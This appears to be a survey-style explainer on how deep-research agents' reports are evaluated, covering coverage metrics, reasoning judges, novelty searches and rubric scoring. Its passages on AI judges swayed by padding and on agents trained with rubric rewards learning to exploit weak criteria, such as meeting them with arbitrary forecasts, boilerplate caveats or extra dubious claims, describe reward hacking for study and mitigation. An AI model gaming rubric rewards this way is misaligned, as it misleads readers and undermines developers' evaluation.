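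A report can score 57% and still contain more than 57% of what its reader needs, because about 80% of the criteria concern relationships three links away from the starting article, and many sensible reports would leave such details out. The criteria also omit anything missing from Wikipedia.

The scores also depend on which model builds the tree. Claude Opus 4.8 built the benchmark, and a newer Claude model, Opus 5, came first. When the researchers rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, Opus 5 still led, but its score fell from 56.8% to 40.2% and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten cases are too few to show how much the original design favored Claude, but the large fall in every tested model's score shows that a coverage percentage means little without the list it was measured against.

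The same method can show where in an agent's work an omission occurred. For seven models on 24 cases, the researchers also scored the material the agents had retrieved. The final reports failed to fully cover 47% of the relationships that this material had covered, and they were more likely to omit details further from the main subject. Some of these cuts were presumably good editing, but an evaluator who suspects an omission should check the agent's search record before concluding that the agent never found the information.

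### Length and padding

A longer report has more chances to mention something on the list. Huang, Yan and colleagues ran seven models with identical tools. The best, Qwen3.8 Max, wrote about 2,300 words per report, and the worst, Gemma, wrote about 630. When the researchers reran 24 cases with a target of 1,200 words, Qwen's coverage fell from 49.1% to 43.3% and Gemma's rose from 32.1% to 34.0%, so the gap shrank from 17 points to 9.

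The models did not keep exactly to the target length. GLM 5.2 came first in the rerun with 44.3%, but it wrote almost 1,500 words, about 300 more than Qwen. A strict word limit would make the comparison fairer, but it would also test how well a model compresses its findings, which matters less to a reader who wants a full report.

Length alone doesn't guarantee coverage. In the main test, Grok 4.5 scored higher than Perplexity's agent with about 1,700 words per report against 9,000.

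ScholarQA-CS2 discourages padding with a second measure:

answer relevance = paragraphs that address the question ÷ all paragraphs

Hwang and colleagues report that deep research agents strayed from the topic more often than they invented things. If 18 of a report's 20 paragraphs are relevant and it covers 12 of 20 necessary points, its answer relevance is 90% and its answer recall is 60%. If the agent then adds ten paragraphs, only two of them relevant, and covers two more points, recall rises to 70% but relevance falls to 67%, so their average drops from 75% to 68%.

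Relevance would have risen to 93% if all ten new paragraphs had been on topic, even with eight of them repeating earlier material. The measure therefore detects digressions but not repetition.

### When the answers are online

Expert reviews are public, so an agent with web access may find the review used as the standard and copy its references. Chaganti cites earlier work showing that agents' scores rise when they retrieve benchmark answers during a test. The usual remedy is to limit the agent to a fixed collection of documents. SurGE's collection contains only titles, abstracts and other catalog information, so an agent can't copy a reference list from a full paper. A fixed collection makes the test repeatable, but the test no longer covers searching the open web. It also can't prevent a model from reproducing a review that was in its training data.

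DRBench Pro has a milder version of this problem because its criteria come from Wikipedia, which any agent can read. Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.9% when it could search only a saved copy of Wikipedia and 36.5% when it used its own web search. The research procedure also differed, so the source may not explain the whole difference. Still, an agent that relies heavily on Wikipedia has an advantage when its reports are checked for omissions against Wikipedia.

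### What benchmarks call coverage

Many benchmarks for AI-written surveys report "coverage" or "recall", but the words mean different things in different benchmarks. The summary below draws on the comparison by Zhang and colleagues and the benchmarks' own definitions. SurveyGen is a benchmark of human-written surveys from several fields, and *SurveyBench* (2025) is the one with the quiz described earlier.

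| Benchmark or system | Name of the measure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SurGE | Recall | Share of the expert survey's references that the report cites |
| SurveyForge | Reference coverage | Overlap with an expert list, calculated more like precision |
| SurveyGen | Key-point recall | Share of the human survey's key points in the report |
| SurveyBench | Coverage | AI judge's rating of whether key subtopics and representative works appear |
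| AutoSurvey | Coverage | AI judges' rating of the text |
| AutoSurvey | Citation recall | Whether sources support the sentences that cite them |

*SurveyX* (2025) describes another system for writing surveys and reports a coverage score of 4.95 out of 5 and a citation recall of 85%. Even a single system could get both of these scores and the recall of under 9% in SurGE, because the coverage score is a judge's rating and citation recall measures support for claims. A system could score well on both and still miss most of the papers an expert would cite.

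A rating is the weakest of these measures of omission unless the judge has a list or reference text to compare with the report. Without one, the judge must rely on its own knowledge of what belongs in the report to notice a missing topic. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers publish how they built the reference list, when their search ended, which alternatives they accepted, and which denominator they used.

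## Judging reasoning, synthesis and novelty

A report can contain every important fact and still do nothing with them. Synthesis is a conclusion that needs several sources together, because none of them establishes it alone. The two paragraphs below describe the same three studies, all invented. The first lists their findings:

> Longer opening hours raised visits to public libraries by 20% (Adair 2021). Another study found no effect (Boone 2022). Most adults who never visit a library work during the day (Castellan 2020).

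The second reconciles them:

> Longer opening hours seem to raise visits to public libraries only when they include evenings. Visits rose by 20% in towns whose libraries stayed open until nine (Adair 2021), but not in towns whose libraries opened an hour earlier in the morning (Boone 2022). One likely reason is that most adults who never visit a library work during the day (Castellan 2020). No study has compared the two schedules in similar towns, so something else about the towns could explain the difference.

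The first sentence of the second paragraph is the synthesis, and citation checks handle such sentences badly. If the agent cited Adair and Boone for it, a program like FACT, which compares a sentence with one source at a time, would probably reject both citations because neither study covers both schedules. An evaluator should exclude these sentences from the citation check and judge them as reasoning.

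Much of the synthesis in a literature survey consists of explaining how works relate. *InsightRAG* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey-writing system that labels each link between two papers as an improvement, extension, comparison or critique. A quick test is to pick some paragraphs that cite several works and check whether they state any such relation.

### Whether the conclusion follows

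A reader can check an argument by writing down its conclusion and evidence, then asking what else must be true for the evidence to support the conclusion. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this connecting assumption a warrant. In the library example, the warrant is that the two groups of towns were otherwise similar, but according to the second paragraph, they may not have been.

Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, use Toulmin's model as part of a scheme for comparing the logic of two reports on the same question. It has eight criteria on three levels:

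| Level | What a reader should be able to do | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-logic | Trace the argument through the report | A clear position that answers the question; a purpose for every section; no contradictions |
| Expositional logic | Understand each step | New ideas introduced before they are used; each passage builds on the last |
| Structural logic | Verify the conclusions | Enough relevant evidence; explicit warrants; suitable qualifications and counterarguments |

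The scheme covers only a report's internal logic, so a well-argued report based on false figures can do well.

Non-experts can detect some of these failures. One report on social classes in China put 1% of households in the second class, 10% in the third, 45% in the fourth and 25% in the sixth to ninth combined. It also put 80 million households in the fifth class, which is another 25% by its own figures. The second to ninth classes therefore add up to 106% of households, even without the first.

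Professional-sounding prose makes missing warrants harder to notice. A market report stated that growth in the biomedical industry had driven demand for cell lysis devices, which break cells open. It didn't explain which laboratory work was growing, or why that work required buying more devices. Another report, on whether to leave a job for a funded PhD at Princeton, described the financial risks and the career benefits but gave no rule for weighing them against each other, such as how many months of savings would make the risk acceptable.

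People need guidance to judge logic consistently. When three trained annotators compared reports without a rubric, any two of them agreed 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.37. General definitions of the eight criteria raised agreement to 79% and kappa to 0.67. Questions that a language model wrote for each pair of reports raised them only slightly more, to 82% and 0.71. Annotators agreed least about contradictions (kappa 0.42), perhaps because someone who misses one of two conflicting figures that are far apart in a report can't notice the conflict.

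Zhao and colleagues also tested AI judges against the annotators' majority verdict. A judge had to pick the right winner twice, once with the reports in each order, so random guessing would succeed about 25% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 69% to 74% of pairs across three sets, grouped by where the questions came from. GPT-4.1 did about as well on two sets but fell to 34% on the third. LogicJudge, which the researchers trained for the task, had the best result on every set, at 73% to 75%, but on the smallest set it beat Qwen3-Max by only one pair out of 102.

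### Planting flaws to test the judge

A judge can agree with people on ordinary pairs of reports and still miss a particular flaw. To test for this, Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage one aspect of each of 300 reports, for example by removing a warrant or adding a contradiction. Two annotators kept only the versions in which the damage was noticeable but not glaring and didn't affect the other criteria. The judge then compared each damaged report with the original, and failed if it rated the damaged one as better or equal on the affected criterion.

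DeepSeek-V3 failed most often, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max failed much less. OpenAI's o3, a model built for long reasoning, was unusually weak at noticing missing warrants and breaks between neighboring passages. The researchers suggest that such models fill the gaps themselves and then accept the argument. A generous human reader does the same, but an evaluator needs to know whether the report actually states each step. Asking the judge to quote the sentence that contains the warrant would be a simple safeguard.

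A second set of tests changed the reports' appearance but kept their logic. Padding the reports with repetition was the most effective way to get a judge to prefer them, and even LogicJudge was vulnerable to this.

Ben Avraham and colleagues had an open-source agent write two full reports on each of ten questions, such as how a 10% price cut would affect an online shop's sales next month. Both reports used the same sources, but one was sound and the other was deliberately flawed. The flawed reports read fluently but contained circular arguments, unsupported causal claims, false equivalences and cherry-picked evidence.

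The researchers scored both versions with RACE and with DREAM's reasoning check, which works as follows:

1. An agent researches the question and writes challenging questions about the reasoning a good report would need.
2. For each one, it makes a validation plan: which reasoning to extract from the report, what to look up elsewhere, and how to compare the two.
3. A second agent carries out the plan, searching where necessary.
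4. It starts from a score of 10 and deducts points for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and ignored counter-evidence.

For the price cut, the agent might plan to find the price elasticity the report assumes, which is the percentage change in unit sales divided by the percentage change in price. If the report assumes −1.5, a 10% cut should raise unit sales by 15%. The agent would look up elasticities for similar products, then check that the report's forecast matches the elasticity it assumes.

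Under RACE, the flawed reports scored about 9% lower on average than their sound versions, though several scored higher. Under DREAM's check, the flawed reports scored about 40% lower.

This is good evidence that a general AI judge can miss serious flaws in a fluent report, but weaker evidence for the proposed remedy. The experiment used only ten pairs, and the metric's scoring rules penalize much the same faults that its designers planted. A lower score doesn't prove that the judge found those faults. The experiment also can't show that searching made the difference, because the two methods use different questions and scoring rules, and a judge can spot a circular argument without searching.

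Searching also mixes errors in evidence with errors in reasoning. A report that reasons correctly from an outdated figure could lose points for its reasoning. Evaluators who use this method should record whether each lost point is due to the evidence or the reasoning, because that determines whether the report needs a new source or a new argument.

### Disagreement and overconfidence

A report can also mislead by leaving out the other side of a dispute or by sounding surer than its evidence allows. The DeepTRACE audit measured both on 168 debate questions, many phrased to favor one answer, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Narayanan Venkit and colleagues called an answer one-sided if it lacked statements for one side of the debate. They called it overconfident if it was one-sided and an AI judge also gave its tone the top score for confidence, 5 out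 of 5. These were some of the results in August 2025:

| System | One-sided | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, ordinary search | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| Bing Chat, ordinary search | 48.7% | 29.5% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper mode | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| You.com, ordinary search | 51.6% | 19.4% |
| You.com, deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% |
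| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% |

The research modes from Perplexity and Microsoft sounded much less certain than the companies' search products, but Microsoft's research mode was one-sided almost twice as often as its search product. A cautious tone therefore doesn't show that a report has covered both sides. The paper's text gives a range of 54.7% to 94.8% for research agents' rates of one-sided answers. However, its table also includes a second You.com agent, ARI, which gave no one-sided answers, so the problem is evidently avoidable.

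Both measures are crude. An answer with forty statements for a proposal and one against counts as balanced, while one that correctly reports a settled question as settled counts as one-sided and could also count as overconfident. The confidence score matched human ratings fairly well (a correlation of 0.72 on 100 answers), but it measures only tone. To judge whether the confidence is justified, an evaluator has to compare the wording of each main conclusion with the number of studies behind it, how strong their designs are, and whether they agree. For the library evidence, "longer hours raise visits" would be too strong, and "longer hours seem to raise visits" would be about right.

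The slant of a question can also affect a report's conclusions. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that GPT-5's research mode gave one-sided answers to both versions of the same debate, each time favoring the user's side. An evaluator can easily repeat this test by asking the agent for two reports, with the question slanted the opposite way in the second. If the reports reach opposite conclusions, those conclusions reflect the wording of the question more than the evidence.

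### Comparison and critical analysis

Scores for synthesis can be far below scores for the visible qualities of the same text. Zhang, Mao and colleagues had three AI judges rate surveys written by nine combinations of writing system and model on a scale of 1 to 5. Average scores ranged from 4.05 to 4.67 for coverage and from 4.15 to 4.41 for structure. They were lower for in-depth comparison of methods (3.18 to 3.62) and for critical analysis, which means explaining why methods differ (3.15 to 3.63).

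Evaluators who want to measure synthesis have to score it separately. In a sample of 40 surveys, academic value (a combined score for comparison, critical analysis and five other criteria) had a correlation of only 0.36 with ratings of the content's visible qualities, 0.24 with outline quality and 0.20 with reference quality.

Human-written surveys scored 4.56 for comparison and 4.70 for critical analysis, but these scores exaggerate the gap between people and AI. Annotators had selected the human surveys because they scored well on these same criteria. The AI surveys were not selected this way, and they came from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

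### Three meanings of novelty

When a judge calls a report "novel" or "insightful", it may mean any of three things, and each requires a different check.

| Meaning | What it depends on | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| New to the reader | What the reader already knows | Ask the reader |
| Absent from any single source | The report's own sources | Compare the conclusion with each source alone, then with all of them together |
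| New to the field | All earlier work | Search for earlier work with the same idea or result |

Checking a conclusion against the report's own sources has three possible outcomes. If one source already contains the conclusion, the report is repeating someone else's idea, which is fine if the idea is attributed. If the sources support the conclusion only in combination, it is a synthesis. If they don't support it even in combination, it is unsupported, however original it sounds.

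Most research reports don't need to be new to the field. But many make claims about all earlier work, such as "No study has compared the two schedules", and testing these claims requires a search.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, built a system for testing novelty in scientific papers, and the same method would work on a report. It has four stages:

1. A language model extracts the paper's main task and one to three claimed contributions. It writes a search query for each, plus two paraphrases in case earlier work used other terms.
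2. A search engine retrieves candidates. The system discards duplicates, weak matches and anything published after the paper under review.
3. The model sorts up to 50 related papers into a tree of topics. It also compares the full text of the paper with up to ten candidates for each contribution.
4. The system writes a report with citations and quoted evidence for each verdict.

In the team's worked example on a method for training AI agents, the searches returned 2,328 results, which filtering reduced to 73 papers. The system reads full texts, an advantage over earlier tools that compared only titles and abstracts, because two papers can describe the same technique in different terms. The team has run it on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The team reports that the system can find closely related papers that authors may have overlooked, but describes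 this analysis as preliminary.

### When the search misses the key paper

A novelty search can show that an idea is old by finding an earlier paper. It can't show that an idea is new, because the earlier paper may exist and the search may have missed it. How much an empty result means depends on *r*, the chance that the search finds the key paper when there is one. Suppose that half of the claims under test are really new, and that the system never mistakes a new claim for an old one. After an empty search:

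chance that the claim is new = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *r*))

The chance is 91% if *r* is 90%, but only 60% if *r* is one in three, compared with 50% before the search.

*QuantumNovelty* (Kashani, 2026) reports a small test in which a system that reviews quantum-computing papers found one of three undisputed landmark papers, each on a different topic. The system retrieved 40 works on each topic. For barren plateaus, a problem in which the training of a quantum circuit stalls, the landmark came first in the results. The system missed the 2014 landmark on the variational quantum eigensolver, a method of estimating a molecule's energy. It also missed the 2019 landmark on quantum convolutional neural networks, where 11 of its 40 results were off topic because one database had returned papers on ordinary neural networks.

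Three topics are too few to estimate the system's success rate, but landmark papers should be among the easiest to find because they are widely cited. Someone who reinvented either of the two missed methods could have received a favorable verdict, along with a list of 40 real papers that made the search look thorough.

A careful comparison can't make up for a poor search. In another test, Kashani gave the system's comparison step eight false claims of improvement over earlier results and eight genuine ones, and it classified all 16 correctly. One false claim came with an empty list of earlier results, and the system has a rule against calling anything new when the list is empty. A rule like that can't detect when a search has returned many earlier results but missed the key paper.

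Before trusting an empty search, an evaluator can easily copy Kashani's test by naming two or three works that any competent search on the topic must find and checking whether they appear. If they don't, the evaluator should reword the queries or follow citations backward and forward from a known paper, as Lin and colleagues' system does. The report should also claim no more than the search supports, so "We found no study that compared the two schedules" is safer than "No study has compared them".

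### Whether AI judges recognize good research

Work can be new and well argued but still not matter much. Evidence on whether AI judges can assess merit is thin.

Kashani's system includes a panel of AI reviewers with a pass mark of 7 out of 10. The panel reviewed four papers that journals later accepted, two of them more than once, and every score fell below the pass mark, between 4.0 and 6.67. It gave one of these papers 4.0 and recommended rejection when it ran on one company's model, but gave the same paper 6.0 and asked for major revisions when it ran on another company's. A similar panel for patents at first raised rejections against all 14 granted patents it examined. After Kashani repaired the software, it allowed five of nine.

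These results suggest that the panels are too harsh, but they can't show whether the panels distinguish good work from bad. As Kashani points out, a panel that rejected everything would have had the same record on the four papers. The journals may also have accepted improved versions of the papers.

A fairer test would show the panel pairs of papers, one accepted and one rejected, and ask it to pick the accepted one. The panel couldn't then succeed just by being harsh or lenient. The test would need many pairs, because guessing is right half the time, and with 100 pairs luck alone can move a score by about ten points either way.

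Doubts about whether AI judges recognize merit matter most when a report recommends which studies to fund or ranks the most promising approaches, and an evaluator should ask an expert about those parts. Judging merit means predicting what other researchers will find worthwhile, while checking an argument means comparing evidence and a conclusion that are both on the page. A model that misjudges merit may therefore still find a contradiction or a missing link between evidence and conclusion, and the better judges in ReportLogic matched people on roughly 70% of pairs.

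In Zhang, Mao and colleagues' study, all three AI judges agreed closely with human ratings of the surveys' suggestions for future work, each with a kappa of at least 0.84. But they were rating whether the suggestions look ahead and address gaps the survey has identified, which a judge can do without knowing whether the research would be worth doing.

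## Scoring a whole report with a rubric

Checks on citations, facts, omissions and reasoning each give a separate result, but ranking agents requires a single score. Many benchmarks get one from a rubric. An AI judge marks the report against each criterion, and a formula combines the marks.

### From criteria to a total

Most rubric scores are weighted averages:

rubric score = sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of weights

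Each criterion gets a mark from 0 (not met) to 1 (fully met). Some rubrics allow only those two marks, while others give partial credit. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has the judge mark each criterion from 0 to 4, then divides the mark by 4. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses no weights, so its score is the share of criteria that the report meets.

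A rubric can also penalize a flaw by giving it a negative weight. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchRubrics*, give an example for the question of whether social media has done society more good than harm:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's finding | Points with partial credit | Points with yes/no marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies at least five areas of society | +5 | Met | +5 | +5 |
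| Mentions a law or policy response | +3 | Not met | 0 | 0 |
| Makes blanket statements, especially about mental health, without citations | −4 | Partly met | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3 | 5 |

A criterion with a negative weight describes a flaw, so marking it "met" lowers the score. A flawless report would earn 8 points, so this one gets 38% with partial credit and 63% without it. Under yes/no marking, a flaw that is only partly present loses no points and a requirement that is only partly met earns none, so the score can be higher or lower than with partial credit.

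The judge usually sees only the report. The prompts in the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) tell it to rely only on what the document explicitly contains. This instruction should stop the judge from filling gaps in an argument, but it also means a false statement can meet a criterion as easily as a true one. *CompareDR* (2026) warns the judge in its prompt that a link in a report doesn't prove the claim beside it. It also lets the judge request one narrow outside check for some criteria, but only if the answer could change the mark.

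### RACE and the reference report

RACE, which scores whole reports in DeepResearch Bench, has a model write new criteria for each task. Du and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The judge model reads the task and decides how much weight to give each of four qualities: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and the final weights are the averages.
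2. For each quality, it writes specific criteria with weights that add up to 1.
3. It reads the report alongside a reference report on the same task and marks both on every criterion.
4. The weights turn these marks into a total, *S*, for each report.

The published score compares the two totals:

RACE score = 100 × *S*(report) ÷ (*S*(report) + *S*(reference))

A report as good as the reference gets 50. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges tended to give every report high marks when they scored each one on its own.

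The formula gives good reports a narrow range of scores. Suppose the judge marks out of 10 and gives the reference an 8. A report marked 9 then scores 52.9, and one marked 10 scores only 55.6. Du and colleagues therefore advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences instead of the raw scores.

In the original tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria and marked the reports, and Google's research agent, running on the same model, wrote the reference reports. The score therefore partly measured how closely a report matched one model's idea of a good one. Sharma and colleagues raise the same concern about circularity. Google's agent came first with 48.9, ahead of OpenAI's with 47.0, but this doesn't prove that the test favored Google.

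RACE also rewards polish, because one of its four scores is for readability. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) summarizes readability as clear structure, fluent language and ease of understanding. An evaluator interested in substance should look at the other three scores separately. Even these come from a judge that doesn't check facts, which is how outdated reports could score well in the experiment described earlier. Du and colleagues also remove citation formatting from the reports before scoring, because long citations can interfere with the judge's scoring, and they use a separate check, FACT, for the citations.

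### Criteria written by people

ResearchRubrics avoids the circularity by having people write every criterion. It has 101 questions on subjects from consumer purchases to history, each with 20 to 43 criteria, for a total of 2,593 criteria. One person drafts each question and its criteria, a second sends them back until they are acceptable, and a third makes the final adjustments.

In the social media example, the first draft read, "Did it talk about different stuff like politics?" The second version required "a few key areas", and the final one required at least five areas, with examples. The final wording leaves a judge much less to interpret, but a report can still meet it while being wrong about all five areas.

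At publication, even the leading agents, from Google and OpenAI, met less than 68% of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed unstated parts of the request or reasoned poorly about what they had found.

The experts who wrote the criteria had strong backgrounds in science and technology and chose subjects they knew, but they were not specialists in each question. So their criteria may miss errors that only a specialist would notice.

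DEER, a benchmark by Han and colleagues, combines a fixed rubric with specialist knowledge. It consolidates 80 existing standards for research and professional reports into seven dimensions and 25 subdimensions, which are broken down into 101 items. Some items are for checking whether a component, such as a statement of scope, is present everywhere it should be in the report, and others are for judging how well the author handled it. Because the same items apply to every report, an evaluator can see that an agent is weak at a particular skill, such as qualifying its conclusions, across all subjects.

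Fixed rubric items can't specify what a report on a particular subject should contain. So for each of DEER's 50 tasks, an expert listed the required content as statements that a judge can check against the report, and another expert in the field reviewed the list. The tasks come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions with known answers. Experts turned each question into a request for a report and removed anything that gave the answer away, so the list can draw on an answer that the agent hasn't seen.

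The judge receives the rubric and the guidance together, and gives each item a mark from 1 to 10 with a short reason. The judge covers five of the seven dimensions, and a separate program checks claims for the other two. Evaluating a report costs about $0.50 to $1.00. The results table averages the seven scores, apparently giving format and style as much weight as analytical soundness, so the individual scores are more informative than the mean.

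### Criteria taken from expert reports

Another way to bring in expertise is to extract criteria from reports that professionals have already written, as DeepResearch Bench II does with one expert report per task. Its criteria are small, separate requirements, so each is easy to judge, but they reflect the choices of the expert who wrote the report.

In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much those choices matter. They grouped 3,079 Chinese financial reports into 99 types, such as reports on how oil and gas producers operate and what they are worth. For each type, a language model identified the questions that analysts repeatedly ask, and the answers were then turned into yes/no checkpoints. This produced 921 questions and 8,160 checkpoints in total.

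A single expert report covered only about half of the questions for its type. When RubricAtlas scored ten agents using only the questions covered by one source report, their average score rose by 10.5 points and their ranking changed. The two rankings agreed on roughly 36 of the 45 pairs of agents (a Kendall's tau of 0.60). This experiment used RubricAtlas's own questions, so it doesn't measure the error in DeepResearch Bench II, but it shows that picking a different expert report can change which agent wins.

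RubricAtlas penalizes flaws more severely than a negative weight does. One of its questions asks which capabilities give an oil company an advantage over its competitors and whether that advantage can last. The report has to name the capabilities, compare them with those of named competitors, and explain what could preserve or erode the advantage. Each of these three requirements has its own checkpoints, and its score is the share of them that the report passes. The question's score is the average of the three scores.

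Suppose a report passes every checkpoint for the capabilities, two of three for the comparison, and none for what could change. It scores (1 + 0.67 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.56. But if it compares the company with an industry average instead of named competitors, a negative criterion sets the whole comparison to zero, regardless of which other checkpoints the comparison passes, and the score falls to 0.33.

When the researchers deleted analyses from reports, the scores for the affected questions fell. Padding the reports did not detectably raise scores, unlike in ReportLogic's tests, where padding was the most effective way to get a favorable verdict from a judge. The accuracy of the AI judges' marking is less certain. The first author, a finance graduate student, judged 300 checkpoints without seeing the AI verdicts and agreed with the two AI judges on 74% and 72% of them (kappas of 0.49 and 0.43). The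 AI judges agreed with each other more closely (kappa of 0.71), which could mean they make some of the same mistakes.

Like the other designs, RubricAtlas scores completeness without checking whether the content is correct. A comparison with three named competitors passes even if all its figures are wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues assess argument validity separately, but exclude it from the score because the two judges agreed too little on it.

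### Current scores

The highest recent scores come from the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), which compares Meituan's agent with the research products from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Benchmark | Leading score at publication | LongCat, September 2026 | Best of the three other products |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench (RACE) | 48.9 | 55.3 | 55.0 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | – | 51.4 | 48.2 |
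| ResearchRubrics | Under 68 | 79.8 | 74.2 |

LongCat's RACE score of 55.3 means the judge gave its reports about 23% more points than the reference reports from April 2025. The rise from 48.9 isn't a clean measure of progress, because the judge changed from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5. LongCat's lead of 0.3 points on this benchmark is too small to mean much. On Meituan's own benchmark, OpenAI's product scored 76.6 and LongCat scored 76.0.

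A score also depends on the software around the model. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models, including Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8, only two tools, search and page reading. The models scored only 44.5 to 48.8 on RACE and 50.8 to 58.0 on ResearchRubrics. The paper's table also lists Google's 2025 agent at 61.5 on ResearchRubrics. That figure comes from the original ResearchRubrics paper and is well below the 68% ceiling in that paper's summary, probably because it is for yes/no marks. Anyone comparing a new score with an old one therefore needs to know the model, the tools, the judge and the marking scheme.

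### What a total hides

*Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) tests whether rubric scores reflect errors in individual claims. Its audit, CLAIMPROBE, splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the agent retrieved. The audit measures hallucinations, misattribution, other citation errors, and how many of the necessary facts the report includes. Strong agents left out key evidence and cited the wrong sources even when their rubric scores remained stable.

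Wu then built CLAIMWRITER, a program that handles only the writing. It extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline based on the user's question, and drafts each section from claims that are still linked to their sources. Wu replaced the writing step in three existing research systems with CLAIMWRITER and left the rest unchanged. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and the reports contained 1.2 to 1.7 times as many of the necessary facts. Overall report quality stayed largely the same.

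Wu designed both the audit and the writer, so the audit may suit the writer's methods. But a measure of overall quality that barely changes when hallucination falls this much is a poor way to detect hallucination.

The result also suggests that many errors arise after the agent has found its evidence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through AI-Q, an Nvidia research system that divides the work among several agents. The paper found that 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the agent that coordinates the others. About 31% of those were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors.

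A rubric's total score can miss factual errors because the rubric covers only a small part of the report. If a report makes 200 claims and its rubric has 26 criteria, most of the claims don't affect any criterion, and the agent loses no points if they are false. Adding up the marks also lets minor successes cancel out a major failure. An agent that loses five points for getting the central fact wrong can win them back by mentioning five side issues worth a point each.

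The second problem is easier to fix. Sharma and colleagues label some criteria mandatory and the rest optional. An evaluator can use these labels to set a minimum standard by ignoring the total score of any report that fails a mandatory criterion.

### Criteria that test facts

A rubric can detect false statements if its criteria contain the facts. Suppose a town built a flood barrier for $40 million. Someone who didn't know the cost could still write the criterion "The report discusses the cost of the barrier," and a report that put the cost at $4 million would meet it. That report would fail the criterion "The report states that the barrier cost $40 million."

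Models that write criteria from the question alone tend to write vaguer ones. Mei and colleagues argue that a model without outside evidence falls back on general qualities such as clarity, coherence and relevance. Their system first searches for facts and common mistakes related to the question, then writes criteria from what it finds. Some of these criteria name a false claim that the report should not make. For example, a report on AI models shouldn't claim that the computation needed for standard attention (the step that relates each word to the others) grows as *n* log *n* with the length of the text.

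Zhu, Wei and colleagues go further and write the question last. Their method, DEEPRUBRIC, works as follows:

1. A language model starts with a broad topic and retrieves documents about it.
2. It divides the topic into narrower questions, and keeps only those that retrieved documents can answer. It repeats this up to three levels down, which produces a tree.
3. It turns the narrowest questions into criteria. Factual criteria come with supporting documents, while logical criteria test comparison and reasoning.
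4. It writes one research question that covers the same material.
5. A different model checks that the evidence supports the criteria and that the question actually asks for what they test. It keeps, revises or discards each set.

To test the criteria, the researchers made a corrupted copy of each of 750 sound reports by altering three to five facts. A judge then scored both versions. The sound report scored higher in 93.87% of pairs when the criteria came from the evidence tree, compared with 86.80% when they were written from the question alone.

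The test is easier than real use, because each corrupted report contained several errors and the judge only had to score it below an otherwise similar report. Someone evaluating a single report with one wrong figure has no correct version to compare it with. The criteria are also only as accurate as their source documents, which came from Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers, and they go out of date when the facts change. Still, 86.80% is a respectable result for the vaguer criteria, and it suggests that the judge sometimes noticed wrong facts even when no criterion specified the right ones.

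### When the score becomes the training goal

Developers also use rubrics to train agents. The agent writes several reports on the same question, an AI judge scores each one with the rubric, and training makes the choices behind the better reports more likely. A common method, which DEEPRUBRIC and Dr.Credit both use, calculates how strongly to encourage or discourage each report:

advantage = (report's reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

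Only differences in reward within the group matter. If four reports are equally accurate but one mentions an extra item on the rubric, training reinforces only that report. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the rewards are close together. An agent that happens to exploit a weakness in the rubric can therefore learn to do so habitually.

An agent can meet many criteria without being right. If a criterion requires a market forecast for 2030, any number will meet it. If it requires a discussion of limitations, a standard paragraph about small samples may be enough, even if the samples were large. Adding a dubious claim may earn points and loses none unless another criterion penalizes it, so a rubric with only positive criteria encourages agents to keep adding claims.

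Developers can add other rewards to limit this. In DEEPRUBRIC, the rubric provides half of the reward. Citation quality provides 20%, correct formatting another 20%, and sufficient use of the search tools 10%. None of these additions checks whether a claim is true. The rubric's factual criteria do, but only for the facts they contain.

Rubrics can also evolve with the agent during training, as they did for DR Tulu, an open research agent with 8 billion parameters. According to Zhu, Wei and colleagues, its rubrics draw on searches and on the reports the agent produces as it trains. The LongCat report also describes them as changing with newly acquired evidence.

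With a fixed rubric, the agent stops learning from a criterion once every report in a group meets it, because that criterion no longer affects the advantage. New criteria can reward facts that only some of the reports contain, or penalize a shortcut that the agent has recently discovered. But they have to be accurate, because if they come from a misleading web page that the agent found, training will reward the agent for repeating the page's claims.

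DEEPRUBRIC's agent achieved results comparable to DR Tulu's with about one-thirteenth of the computing time for this stage of training, which its designers credit to more reliable criteria. In Dr.Credit's later comparison on four benchmarks, DEEPRUBRIC's agent averaged 55.2 and DR Tulu averaged 55.5. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, describes DR Tulu's successor, which trains on questions whose checks come from a fixed collection of documents.

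Scoring only the finished report also rewards every step behind a good report equally, including pointless searches. Dr.Credit, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, therefore rewards individual steps as well. For each criterion, it records the evidence found so far and credits a page only if it adds something new. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained this way scored 61.7 on average, compared with 58.2 for the same training without rewards for individual steps.

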